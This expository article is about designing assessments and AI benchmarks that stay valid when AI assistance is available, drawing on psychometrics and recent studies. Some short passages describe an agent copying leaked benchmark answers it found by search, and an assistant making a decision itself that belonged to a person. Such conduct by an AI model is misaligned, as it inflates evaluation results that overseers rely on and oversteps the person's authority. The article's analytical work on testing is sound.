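# Designing tests that stay valid when the test-taker has a capable AI assistant

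## What a test score claims, and what an assistant changes

A test is a way to judge someone from a small sample of their work. An examiner reads a student's answers to thirty questions and infers how the student would do on thousands of others. An employer gives an applicant an afternoon's work and uses the result to decide whether to offer them a job that may last years. Both assume that the person who handed in the work did it themselves. Large language models, the AI systems behind today's chat assistants, have made that assumption much less safe, because a test-taker with access to one can often submit a complete and correct answer without working anything out. This problem affects schools, employers, researchers who test AI systems, and those who measure how far access to AI helps people do dangerous things.

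Take two applicants for a job as a laboratory technician. A written question asks how much of a 2-molar stock solution they need to make 250 millilitres at 0.1 molar. Both submit the same answer, 12.5 millilitres, with the same line of working. Asha worked it out. Ben pasted the question into an AI assistant and sent back the reply unread. The marker gives both full marks, and rightly, since the answers are identical. But the employer wants to know who can prepare solutions at the bench, and on that point Asha's mark is some evidence and Ben's is next to none. Ben's paper mostly shows that the assistant can do dilution problems. As Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, write of such a candidate, "the score measures the AI". (Their paper sets out the theory behind a test of AI use called the SIAA Standard, so they have a design of their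 own to defend.)

Most real cases fall between Asha and Ben. A candidate might ask the assistant for the formula and do the arithmetic, or do everything alone and have the assistant check it. Either way, the candidate would get the same mark as Asha and Ben.

### Construct and validity

Psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational measurement, had terms for this kind of problem long before chat assistants. The construct is the attribute a test is meant to measure, here skill in preparing solutions. Validity is how well evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of the test's scores.

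Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of what scores mean, rather than of the test itself, though people commonly speak of "a valid test". He held that scores depend on the people responding and the setting as well as the questions. For example, Asha and Ben got the same mark on the same question, but the interpretation of that mark was sound for only one of them. Shepard (2016) concluded that researchers should organise validation around particular uses of a test. An old examination can therefore lose its supporting evidence even when its questions stay the same, if researchers gathered that evidence when test-takers could not consult an AI.

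Messick named two major ways an interpretation of a test score can go wrong. In construct under-representation, the test leaves out part of the attribute it is meant to measure. In construct-irrelevant variance, scores depend on something besides that attribute, which can make them too high or too low. A history exam written in difficult prose gives poor readers scores that understate their knowledge of history. A reading test built on a famous passage gives people who already know the passage scores that are, in Messick's phrase, "invalidly high". He called this effect construct-irrelevant easiness. Peh and colleagues class copied AI answers as a new and unusually powerful source of it.

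Banning the assistant stops it from making the test too easy, but may make the test too narrow. If technicians at this laboratory work with an assistant all day, a test without one leaves out part of the job: knowing what to ask, noticing a wrong reply, and deciding when to ignore the assistant. A ban can therefore protect one interpretation of the score and damage another. Messick conceded that what counts as irrelevant is "a tricky and contentious issue". His example was skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which an examiner might treat as noise in a test of mathematical knowledge but as part of the target in a test of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers called mathematical power. Test designers need to say what a score is for before they can decide whether help from an AI contaminates it.

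Later theorists turned this into a procedure. In Kane's 2013 version, which Peh and colleagues adopt, whoever uses a test has to defend a chain of four inferences. Scoring goes from what the candidate did to a mark. Generalisation goes from that mark to how the candidate would do on the whole range of similar tasks. Extrapolation goes from there to performance in real life, and the last inference goes from that to a decision, such as whom to hire. Each inference rests on assumptions and needs its own evidence.

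Suppose the employer allowed AI. The scoring holds, in the narrow sense that the marker gave a correct answer the mark it deserved. Generalisation probably holds too, because Ben would paste in twenty more dilution problems with much the same success. The usual consistency statistics can therefore look healthy even though extrapolation from the test to the job fails. At the bench, Ben may face a mislabelled bottle or a step that nobody wrote down as a question. His marks are no evidence of how he would handle either, so they can't justify the decision to hire him.

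The chain would break at a different step in two variations of this case. If the employer had forbidden AI, it would already break at scoring, because the marking scheme credits Ben with a performance he did not give. If the job really consisted of written problems like these, with an assistant at hand, the extrapolation would hold as a prediction about Ben together with the assistant. The chain would then break at the decision, because any applicant who can paste a question would do equally well and the employer would have no reason to prefer Ben to the next one.

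### Working with a tool, and working after it

The idea that a person and a machine might earn a score together is older than language models. In *Partners in Cognition*, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) asked whether ability belongs to the individual or to the joint system. They distinguished effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person works in partnership with it, from effects *of* a technology, which remain when the person later works without it. A later essay, *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies*, compares the first to playing the piano more rhythmically while a metronome ticks, and the second to having become a more rhythmic player.

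The two can differ, and test designers have to be clear about which one they want to measure. Research on open-book exams offers a small example. Peh and colleagues cite experiments by Agarwal and colleagues in which students scored higher with the book open, but the advantage had disappeared by the time they took a delayed test.

A test-taker's unaided score is what they achieve with no AI assistant, and their aided score is what they achieve while free to use one. The effect *with* the AI is the gap between the two scores at one moment. The effect *of* the AI is the change in someone's unaided score, whether a gain or a loss, after a period of working with the assistant.

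In 1991 two quantities were more or less enough. Salomon and colleagues argued that both kinds of effect depend on the person's "mindful engagement" in the partnership, and a person who did not engage got little out of the software of the time. Ben, however, got full marks without engaging at all. His case requires a third quantity, the AI-alone score, which is the score the assistant gets on the same task when the person only passes it on. Peh and colleagues describe it as the baseline for seeing what the person contributed.

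An invented example shows why all three scores matter. Suppose Ben scores 40 out of 100 unaided and 85 aided. If the AI alone also scores 85, he may have done no more than pass on its answers. If it scores 60, he and the assistant did better together than either did alone. If it scores 95, his involvement lowered the score by ten marks, although an employer who saw only his own two scores would see a large improvement. Subtracting the AI-alone score from the aided score is a crude measure, because a difference of zero could hide a person who corrected five of the assistant's answers and spoiled five others. The AI-alone score also varies with the model and with elicitation, which is the effort put into getting the model's best performance. Designers can also ask how the AI alone would do on a single test item. The item's AI floor is the chance of passing it with the best low-effort use of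 the AI, such as pasting in the question and copying the reply.

### Books, calculators, and a tool that finishes the task

Testing organisations have allowed tools in exams before, and each time they had to decide what the candidate would still have to do. This was fairly simple for open-book exams because a book supplies facts but does not apply them. Examiners learned to ask candidates to apply facts rather than look them up.

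Calculators took longer to gain acceptance. One worry was about effects of the tool, that pupils who used calculators would lose their arithmetic skills. Research in the 1980s was mostly reassuring. Hembree and Dessart's 1986 review, which Peh and colleagues cite, found that using calculators alongside traditional teaching did not harm paper-and-pencil skills, except in grade 4. The College Board, which sponsors the SAT, the American college-entrance test, was still cautious. Pitsch (1990), in *S.A.T. Revisions Will Be Included In Spring '94 Test*, reported that questions about calculators had helped delay its trustees' decision on a revised test. The trustees approved the revision that autumn, and from 1994 students could use a calculator on the SAT for the first time.

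In *Optional Use of Calculators on a Mathematical Test*, Dorans and Lawrence (1994) studied SAT mathematics questions with and without calculators. They found that some questions became inappropriate when calculators were allowed, because they then measured quite different skills. A hypothetical question asking for 17 per cent of 350, for example, would test arithmetic without a calculator and typing with one. They also found a problem with comparing scores between editions of a test. Statisticians often make this comparison using an anchor, a set of questions that both groups of candidates answer. Since a calculator makes some questions easier, the anchor works only if both groups answer it under the same condition. Otherwise, the calculator's effect looks like a difference in ability between the groups.

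Average scores on the revamped SAT rose in 1995. *Math and Verbal Scores Up on Revamped SAT* (Ponessa, 1995) reports that officials denied the test had become easier and credited students who had taken record numbers of honors-level courses. They may well have been right, but the higher averages alone could not show this, because both the students and the test had changed.

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tracks what American pupils know, classifies each mathematics question by the role a calculator plays in solving it. NCES's *What Does the NAEP Mathematics Assessment Measure?* describes three types. Calculator-inactive questions neither require nor suggest a calculator, calculator-neutral questions can be solved without one, though some pupils may choose to use it, and calculator-active questions are very difficult without one. Pupils work without a calculator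 on about two-thirds of the assessment and may use one on the rest, so NAEP in effect measures both unaided and aided performance.

All three NAEP categories assume that the pupil still has something to do, but on certain questions a calculator can already do the whole task. Calculators with a computer algebra system (CAS) can factor an expression or solve an equation and display the exact symbolic answer. The College Board's *SAT Calculator Policy* bans them on the ground that they "can affect accurate assessment of the math abilities" that the SAT is designed to test. The testing software gives everyone an ordinary graphing calculator instead. Texas Instruments, which makes several of the banned models, tells customers that the policy changed in May 2025, but the College Board calls its new guidelines a clarification. The College Board still allows CAS calculators on its Advanced Placement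 exams, which test a different construct, and explains that they do not present the same problem there.

An AI assistant is like a CAS calculator for nearly every subject at once. Peh and colleagues write that a calculator does not decide what to compute, whereas an assistant given the task can often do all of it. This undermines the redesign that worked for books and calculators, because the assistant may also be able to do the part of the question reserved for the candidate. Another way to control a helper is to script it. To test collaboration, the 2015 round of PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds, paired each student with computer agents that behaved identically for everyone taking a given task. Scripting an AI assistant would make it equally fair but would also remove its unpredictable mistakes, and handling those is a large part of what an employer might want to test. Peh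 and colleagues conclude that designers should leave the assistant unscripted, fix which model it is, and show that the AI alone does not pass a question before using it. This standard is demanding, and a question that meets it with one model may fail it with the next.

### Three test-takers

The test-taker need not be a person. Messick used "score" for any summary of consistent performance, including the performance of groups and objects, so his account of validity applies to machines with little change.

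When a person takes a test alone, the test is meant to measure what they can do unaided, so help from an assistant threatens the score's validity. When an AI system takes a test, the test is meant to measure what the system can do with the tools and elicitation the testers gave it. The system may search the web, run code or call other models, and a good score may be partly due to that help. When a person takes a test with an AI, the test can be meant to measure either how well the pair performs or how much the person adds, which are different constructs. The aided score is enough to measure the pair's performance, but measuring the person's contribution also requires the score the AI gets on its own.

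Experimenters who study people working with AI usually want to measure uplift, the change in human performance caused by access to an AI system, relative to a stated comparison. An uplift trial is an experiment, usually randomised, that compares participants who receive the AI access being tested with a control group, the participants in the same study who do not. A reference point is a fixed or moving standard that researchers use to compare results across studies or over time. A human baseline is the human performance on a task that researchers compare with an AI system's score.

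Reports often fail to distinguish between these last three. A control group allowed to use a search engine is suitable for measuring what a new assistant adds to search, but it does not supply an unaided score. If the people who set a human baseline consulted an assistant without saying so, the comparison is partly between one AI system and another.

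## How much a question reveals when the AI can answer it alone

The dilution question gave the employer almost no evidence about Ben, because the assistant could answer it without him. Many questions are less clear-cut. If an assistant gets a question right in three attempts out of ten, a correct answer is still some evidence about the person who submitted it. Peh and colleagues work out how much evidence using item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that testing companies have long used to allow for guessing in multiple-choice tests.

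### The curve that links ability to a pass

A raw mark mixes up the candidate with the paper. Twenty-four out of thirty could come from a strong candidate on a hard paper or a middling one on an easy paper. Item response theory pulls the two apart by modelling the chance that a particular person passes a particular question. It places people and questions on one scale: each person has an ability, written θ (theta), and each question has a difficulty, b. Someone whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance of passing. The chance climbs towards certainty for abler people and sinks towards zero for weaker ones, so a plot of chance against ability is an S-shaped curve. The usual formula for it is

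F = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a, the question's discrimination, sets how steeply the curve rises.

The scale's zero and units are arbitrary, so we can set the dilution question's difficulty to 0 and its discrimination to 1. Suppose Asha's ability is 2 and Ben's is −2. Without an assistant, Asha's probability of passing is 0.88 and Ben's is 0.12. Asha is about seven times as likely to pass as Ben, so a pass is decent evidence of ability for a single question.

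Peh and colleagues use "ability" for skill at the human part of a task done with an AI, which need not match the ability to do the task unaided. (Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, found the two to be related but separate traits.)

### Copying as a second way to pass

Now give both candidates an assistant that produces a passing answer with probability c when someone pastes the question in. If nothing equally lazy works better, c is the question's AI floor. Peh and colleagues assume that a person who can do the human part of the question does it and passes, while a person who can't falls back on copying and passes with probability c. The chance of being able to do it is F. The remaining 1 − F of the time, the person copies. Adding the two routes gives

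P = F + (1 − F)c = c + (1 − c)F

The curve is still S-shaped, but its left-hand end now approaches c instead of zero. Psychometricians call this formula the three-parameter logistic model and have used it since the 1960s for multiple-choice questions, where a candidate who doesn't know the answer can still guess it. When c comes from guessing, the number of options roughly limits it, to about one in five with five options. When c comes from an AI, it can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and at 1 everybody answers correctly and the curve is a flat line.

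With a floor of 0.5, Asha's chance of passing rises to 0.94 and Ben's to 0.56, so she is only 1.7 times as likely to pass as he is. A failure is still as strong a piece of evidence as before, because Ben remains about seven times as likely to fail as Asha, but failures are half as common. With a floor of 0.95, a pass is almost worthless as evidence, and Ben fails only about once in 23 attempts.

### The cost in extra questions

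Psychometricians call the amount a question helps to estimate someone's ability its information. To calculate it, they square the slope of the curve at that ability and divide by P(1 − P), where P is the chance of passing. A steep slope means that a small difference in ability noticeably changes the chance of passing. P(1 − P) is the variance, or noise, of a pass-or-fail result.

Without a floor, the slope is aF(1 − F) and the information works out as a²F(1 − F). A floor multiplies the slope by 1 − c, because the curve has less height left to climb, and it multiplies the chance of failing by the same amount. After some cancelling, the share of the original information that survives is

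(1 − c)F / P

At the question's own difficulty, F is one half and P is (1 + c)/2, so the share becomes (1 − c)/(1 + c). For a floor of 0.5, the share is 0.5/1.5, or one third. Calculating the information from the slope and variance gives the same share. With a discrimination of 1 and no floor, the slope, variance and information are all 0.25. With the floor, the slope is 0.125, the variance is 0.1875 and the information is 0.083.

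Information adds up across questions, so a designer needs three questions with a floor of 0.5 to get as much information as from one that the assistant can't pass. The last column of the table gives the number of trial runs needed to show that a floor is no higher than the figure on the left, if copying fails in every run.

| AI floor | Information kept at the question's own difficulty | Questions needed to do the work of one without a floor | Trial runs needed |
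|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 1.11 | 59 |
| 0.10 | 82% | 1.22 | 29 |
| 0.20 | 67% | 1.50 | 14 |
| 0.30 | 54% | 1.86 | 9 |
| 0.50 | 33% | 3.00 | 5 |

The loss is worse for weak candidates. A floor of 0.5 leaves about 11 per cent of the information at Ben's ability and about 47 per cent at Asha's. So a floor does most harm to tests that separate people with no skill from people with a little, such as those an employer uses to screen out unqualified applicants. If a question is marked out of 20 instead of pass or fail, and copying earns 14 marks on average, skilled candidates can beat copiers by six marks at most.

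The assistant also adds noise to test scores, because the same pasted text can produce a good reply for one candidate and a poor one for the next. Designers can measure this noise by submitting the same input many times, but within a test they can only average it out by asking more questions.

### Measuring the floor before anyone sits the test

Analysts usually estimate the guessing rate on a multiple-choice question from candidates' answers after the test, but these estimates are known to be unreliable. As *On the Identifiability of 3- and 4-Parameter Item Response Theory Models* explains, few candidates are weak enough to have to guess on an easy question, and a small error in the slope can mask a small error in the guessing rate. The AI floor, which is how often the AI answers correctly on its own, is easier to estimate because designers can measure it directly. They paste the question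 into the model that candidates will use, mark the reply, and repeat. Peh and colleagues call this the Copy & Paste Test.

Copying can fail several times in a row even when the floor is not low. If the true floor were 0.45, copying would fail on each run with probability 0.55, and on five runs in a row with probability 0.55 to the fifth power, or about 0.05. By the usual 95 per cent standard, then, five failures out of five show only that the floor is below 0.45. Ten out of ten show that it is below 0.26, and it takes 29 out of 29 to show that it is below 0.10. The SIAA Standard currently screens each question with five runs. That will catch questions the assistant can nearly always answer, but, as Peh and colleagues acknowledge, it does not certify a low floor. Designers also have to check that a careful user can earn full marks, since copying will fail on an impossible question too.

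A candidate can copy by pasting the whole question once, pasting it in pieces, passing each new message to the assistant as it arrives, or running a mechanical clean-up over the reply. Whichever method works best sets the floor, because candidates who want to copy will look for it and others will hear about it. *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, a 2024 study, suggests how much the method can matter. It tested eight ways of prompting GPT-4 on questions from 50 courses at EPFL, a Swiss university. The model answered 65.8 per cent correctly on average, but for 85.1 per cent of the questions at least one of the eight prompts produced a correct answer. The higher figure somewhat overstates what a copier could get, since a copier with eight different answers wouldn't know which to send.

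Testing several strategies also takes more runs, because each strategy adds another chance of a misleading result through luck. With four strategies and the standard correction for multiple tests, a designer would need 42 clean runs of each, instead of 29, to show that the floor is below 0.10. The designer also has to decide what counts as low effort. Peh and colleagues exclude any strategy that involves reading the materials closely and catching the assistant's mistakes, because this is the skill they want to measure.

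These estimates apply only to the model used to make them. When the model changes, any floor that depends on its behaviour may move, and the average won't show which ones have. *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026) had Google's Gemini classify the same twelve mathematics tasks twice, seven weeks and one model update apart. Its overall accuracy held steady, but the tasks it classified correctly changed. Peh and colleagues therefore treat a new model as a new edition of the test, for which designers rerun every question, retire those whose floors have risen too far, and use anchor questions to link the old scores to the new.

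Small changes in wording can affect how much a question reveals. On one question, the designers added six facts to the materials to close some gaps. This didn't change the human part of the task, but when they pasted the whole question into the assistant, the share of replies containing its characteristic fault fell from 9 in 10 to 4 in 10. Taken at face value, that raises the floor for this strategy from 0.1 to 0.6 and cuts the information kept from 82 per cent to 25 per cent.

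### What holds a floor down

Some questions are safe from copying because of how the task is built. A message might arrive halfway through and change the right answer, or the candidate might have to step in and stop an automated process. A reply the assistant wrote before the message came can't take it into account, and pasting text doesn't stop the process. Peh and colleagues prove that the chance of passing such a question by copying is exactly zero, however good the model, provided that the copier fixes the input in advance and doesn't take the required action.

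The proviso matters because the proof doesn't cover someone who relays each new message to the assistant, or software that reads the screen and clicks for itself. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested three commercial browser agents on an online survey in February 2026. Perplexity's agent completed it in ten out of ten attempts, Claude in five and Gemini in none. A survey is much easier than a work task, and a test can block other software. But the test then relies partly on that block, because the proof covers only the assistant that the test provides.

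Other questions are safe only because the model tends to make a particular mistake, such as leaving a placeholder in a letter that any careful person would fill in before sending. If it does so in nine replies out of ten, the floor is 0.1. The protection disappears when the developer fixes the mistake or a candidate finds a mechanical way to remove its traces. Computing teachers have had similar experiences with assignments that models did poorly on. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where one participant said that AI-resistant programming assignments were no longer possible, and the discussion leader replied that they were possible but might last a semester.

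The remaining defence is to switch the assistant off. In the SIAA Standard, the candidate submits the work, the system locks it, and the candidate then answers short questions about it unaided. An answer counts as right if it describes the work correctly, even if the work itself is wrong, because the marker has dealt with that fault elsewhere. Ben would have to say how much stock solution he told the laboratory to use, and why. Better models don't directly weaken this defence, though a candidate who copies a reply but reads it carefully before sending it may still pass.

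Honest candidates probably face the greater risk. Peh and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain their own code, including many whose code passed every test. The study predates ChatGPT, so copying from a chat assistant can't be the reason. Some teachers at the workshop also saw students get stuck on "what if" questions about projects they had done themselves. A poor explanation is weak evidence of copying, and fluent speakers and writers may have an advantage unrelated to the skill being tested.

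### Missed errors and false alarms

Much of the skill of working with an assistant is checking what it produces. If a test of this skill plants errors in a draft and counts only how many the candidate corrects, someone who distrusts everything and rewrites every sentence would get a perfect score.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, deals with this by counting two rates. The hit rate H is the share of errors the candidate corrects, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of true statements the candidate wrongly changes. Sensitivity, written d′, is

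d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

where z converts a proportion into its position on the bell curve. Suppose one candidate corrects 80 per cent of the errors and spoils 20 per cent of the true statements, while a more suspicious one corrects 95 per cent of the errors and spoils 80 per cent of the true statements. On hits alone the suspicious candidate wins. On sensitivity the first scores 1.68 and the second 0.80. Anyone who changes true and false statements at the same rate scores zero.

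The theory separates sensitivity from the criterion, which is how readily someone calls a statement wrong. The best criterion depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. In a laboratory where a wrong concentration could ruin a week's samples, it makes sense to recheck many figures that turn out to be correct. But people can become more suspicious without getting better at spotting errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites interventions that made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of specific pieces of AI misinformation.

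The SIAA Standard places true but surprising statements next to planted errors, and to pass, a candidate must catch the errors and leave the true statements alone. A program inserts the errors after the model has replied, because the model refused to write falsehoods on request in all five attempts. These questions also have a weakness, because the assistant corrected every error in all 15 runs when the test's designers gave it a faulty draft together with its source.

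### Seven hundred attempts at copying

In the last week of October 2026, the designers of the SIAA Standard ran about 700 low-effort attempts at their own questions on an unnamed current commercial model. Sixteen of the questions were intended for the main test, and ten were simpler starting-level tasks. The designers pasted in the whole task in 326 runs, pasted it in pieces in 260, and used relaying and other variations in the rest.

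The assistant handled most of the features that examiners traditionally use to make a task harder. It got a multi-step calculation right five times out of five, noticed two conflicting figures ten times out of ten, and followed a rule in the materials every time. Moving facts into a side panel made no difference once someone had pasted them in. Hints backfired because they did some of the candidate's thinking, and the assistant could use them too. One task contained two sentences pointing out what the candidate ought to notice. With those sentences, the assistant mostly made the right choice, which was to hand a decision back to the person entitled to make it. Without them, it recommended a course of action itself in seven or eight runs out of ten.

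A popular piece of advice is to chain problems so that each answer feeds into the next. Ding (2025) recommends this in *Designing AI-Resilient Assessments Using Interconnected Problems*, arguing that language models' difficulty with long chains of reasoning is built into their architecture and unlikely to go away. The five correct runs on one multi-step calculation don't refute this for a project that lasts weeks. But Ding's evidence is grades from three data science courses, and it includes no runs of a model attempting the projects alone. Scores on the chained projects also correlated at above 0.9 with scores on ordinary homework, which Ding believes AI had inflated. If so, it is hard to see how the projects resisted AI.

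In ten of the 16 questions for the main test, the work itself was enough to stop a candidate who only copied from the assistant. Five more relied entirely on the follow-up questions, which candidates answer with the assistant off. An assistant could pass every version the designers tried of the remaining question, so candidates have to do it unaided. The designers then checked the ten against the strongest strategies they could construct. Three held up in every condition, three held up only if the candidate pasted once and didn't relay later messages, and four had to rely on the follow-up questions. The designers had accepted two of the three that held up in every condition because of their structure, without running them, so only one of the 16, a checking question, held up against every strategy in actual runs.

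In November the team graded 155 plain copied answers to 12 of the questions, and one passed. The pooled pass rate was below 1 per cent, but each question had about 13 runs on average, and 13 failures out of 13 show only that a question's floor is below 0.21. Earlier runs had also shown that plain copiers are the easier kind to stop. Of the 155 answers, 85 met the basic standard, meaning the work was correct and safe. The designers had set the pass mark above that level, which partly explains the low pass rate.

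Simulated careful candidates did much better, passing five of the six questions, but they were played by an AI. Unless its instructions contained the skill the questions test, this means that an AI system told to take the test carefully can pass most of it, and a candidate who managed to bring in such a system would need little skill. The AI was also poor at playing bad candidates, because it mostly kept acting carefully even when the team told it to share too much data or check excessively.

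There are other reasons for caution. The designers revised the questions against the same model until they passed, which makes the final versions look better than they are. Most conditions had only five or ten runs. Anthropic's Claude marked the runs and drafted the paper, and all the human authors work for the Straits Institute for Applied AI, which is developing the test commercially. The transcripts are secret because they contain questions still in use. The negative results are more convincing, because the test's developer has little to gain from reporting that most of its defences failed.

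### Real test-takers

Peh and colleagues admit that "knowledge or fallback" is a simplification. Their formula can also be written as P = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − F), which shows that it assumes the candidate fails only when the person and the AI would both have failed, so access to the assistant can never lower the candidate's chance of success.

Wrong advice from an AI does lower people's scores in practice. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed an experiment in which 1,621 people answered questions either alone or with written advice from an AI that they couldn't talk to. On every question the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than those without it. The advice evidently misled some people who would have been right alone. In a separate data set, people could chat with the AI and improved even on questions that it couldn't solve alone, which departs from the formula in the other direction. Peh and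 colleagues could reply that their F stands for skill at working with an AI, so it may well exceed someone's unaided score. That would defend the formula, but it also means that nobody can predict an aided score from an unaided one and a floor.

People also differ in how readily they copy. Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, gave 212 university students access to GPT during an assignment and went through their chat logs. Seventy-five mainly copied, 38 didn't use the assistant, and the other 99 mostly tried the problems first, checked the replies or corrected them. Students with more prior knowledge were less likely to copy or to go without the assistant. This fits the idea that people copy when they lack the skill, although that idea doesn't account for the 38 who didn't use the assistant.

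If someone who can't do a question copies the AI's answer only half the time, their personal floor is half the question's floor, and they will score below an equally unskilled person who always copies. Part of the difference between candidates' scores then reflects willingness to copy, and adding questions won't average it out, because the same people are more willing to copy throughout the test. In *Modeling person guessing as a random effect*, Sideridis and Alghamdi (2026) simulated multiple-choice tests in which people varied in their tendency to guess. They found that a model with a single guessing rate per question gave distorted estimates of difficulty and of the floor itself. They generated the data from their own rival model, which gave that model an advantage, but the problem is real. The AI floor is best read as what a determined copier could get, and a cautious designer should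 plan for that person.

People seem to copy from an AI when it can answer the question. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared how long students spent on word problems, which an AI can easily answer, and graph problems, which it can't. After ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems in unsupervised mathematics assessments fell by 11.6 per cent relative to graph problems. There was no such change in supervised assessments.

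An economics course at Brown University in spring 2026 may show what happens when the floor is close to 1. The professor set a take-home midterm and then a supervised final. Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, analysed the published scores of the 59 students who finished the course. The average fell from 95.7 on the midterm to 48.8 on the final, and the correlation between students' scores on the two exams was 0.06. In simulated classes where both exams measured the same proficiency, the correlation was roughly 0.4 to 0.7, even with allowances for anxiety, a harder final and a ceiling on marks. Two studies of unsupervised testing from before modern assistants found correlations of 0.58 and 0.59.

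If every student could pass every midterm question by copying, the midterm would carry no information about any of them. In that case, the formula predicts high midterm marks that don't correlate with marks on the final. But a final on largely different material could also have removed the correlation, even with no AI involved. Topaz and Bahl conclude that the scores aren't enough to distinguish these explanations or to identify any student who copied.

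## Benchmarks for AI systems that can use tools and other models

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. In the simplest kind, a language model answers using only what it has learned and what it can work out. In a tool-augmented evaluation, it may also search the web, run code or call other models. Allowing tools is fair because people use these models with tools too, but it makes it harder to say what the score measures.

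### The model and everything around it

A language model on its own only takes in text or images and writes text. To let it use tools, engineers run it inside a program called a harness, which gives the model a list of available tools. When the model writes a request, such as a search or a few lines of code, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes its next step. This continues until the model answers or uses up its budget, which testers often set in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The harness must also select what to keep when the text grows too long for the model to take in at once. A benchmark score therefore reflects the whole system, including the model, its tools and instructions, the harness and the budget.

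Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how much tools can affect scores on two benchmarks, Chartography and BenchCAD. Chartography is a set of 100 tasks on specialised charts. In BenchCAD, a model looks at pictures of a mechanical part, writes code that reproduces its shape, and receives a score between 0 and 1. In the runs with tools, the model could crop the image and use code to examine it.

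| Model | Chartography, no tools | Chartography, with tools | BenchCAD, no tools | BenchCAD, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% | 0.437 | 0.843 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% | 0.376 | 0.675 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% | 0.366 | 0.821 |

Tools roughly doubled Fable 5.1's score on both Chartography and BenchCAD. They also cut its lead over Opus 5 on Chartography from 13 points to about 3. On BenchCAD, Fable 5 was slightly ahead of Opus 5 without tools but far behind it with them, so a buyer who saw only the result without tools would have picked the wrong model for work done with tools.

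The effect of tools depends on the task. On ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3 per cent without tools and 93.9 per cent with them. It had little room to improve, and cropping and measuring tools probably help less with proofs than with charts.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects. Its makers intended them to be hard even for specialists and difficult to answer with a quick internet search. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, hugobowne gives Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview: 56.8 per cent without tools and 64.7 per cent with web search and code.

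Anthropic has changed the test set-up between releases, so part of any difference in this score may not come from the model itself. Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens per question, and its harness condensed the text every 50,000 tokens to make room. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in September, it capped the total at 1 million tokens and did no condensing. Changes like these could raise or lower the score.

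The harness can matter as much as the tools. On GDP.pdf, a benchmark of 100 real-world prompts about PDF documents, Fable 5 passed 29.8 per cent. thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the figure rose to 72.7 per cent with an internal harness and 87.6 per cent with Python tools. Scores also depend on the marker. Anthropic marked answers to DRACO, a test of research reports, with one of its own models because the original marker, a Google model, was no longer available. The DRACO paper had found that the choice of marker could shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the order of the systems.

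A larger budget usually raises a model's score, but not always. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a change to a software project is good enough for the project to accept. *Claude Fable 5.2* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 49.1 per cent on this benchmark at its second-highest effort setting, at a cost of $14.19 a task. At the highest setting, the model scored 45.7 per cent and cost $44.70 a task.

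A benchmark tests a system's safeguards along with its underlying model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards that block some requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Mythos scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 55.8 per cent. The standard error of each score was up to 2 points, so chance could explain some of the gap but probably not all of it.

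### How search breaks a closed-book question

A closed-book question is meant to test a model's knowledge and reasoning, but a web search can expose the answer even when no one intends to cheat. Suppose a question about the symmetry of an unusual crystal would take a physicist an hour. An agent, meaning a model that takes a series of actions towards a goal, searches for a distinctive phrase from the question. One result has the benchmark's name in its address and leads the agent to a paper that quotes the question as an example and notes that most models miss one of the crystal's axes. Another search finds a copy of the dataset, which includes both the question and its answer. The agent then answers correctly, but the result doesn't show whether it could have solved the problem without finding the answer.

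*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) names each of these stages. A benchmark is contaminated when the model has access to its questions or answers. Finding the address is benchmark metadata leakage, which can shift the agent's attention from the subject to the test. Finding the paper is question-context leakage, because its remarks narrow down the possible answers. Finding the dataset is explicit answer leakage, which reduces the task to looking up a table entry. This last stage resembles Ben's copying, except that the AI does the copying.

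In the coding benchmark SWE-bench, a model receives a real software project as it stood before programmers made a particular change. The model has to make that change, and tests check the result. The programmers' solution is usually in the project's public history, so an agent that can browse the web may find it and copy it.

Switching off the internet prevents this, but a model can still reproduce solutions it memorised in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company abandoned a version of the benchmark that it had published in August 2024. Many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions, and models had seen some of the problems before. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 had each memorised some of the original fixes. The site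 also notes that OpenAI might gain from dropping a contaminated test that made its rivals look better. That possible motive is a reason to check the audit, although the memorisation finding also applied to OpenAI's own GPT-5.2.

OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Models got much better at programming in that time, but the same two kinds of leak could also have contributed to the rise, because Pro also takes its tasks from the history of software projects. The pass rate can't show how much the leaks contributed.

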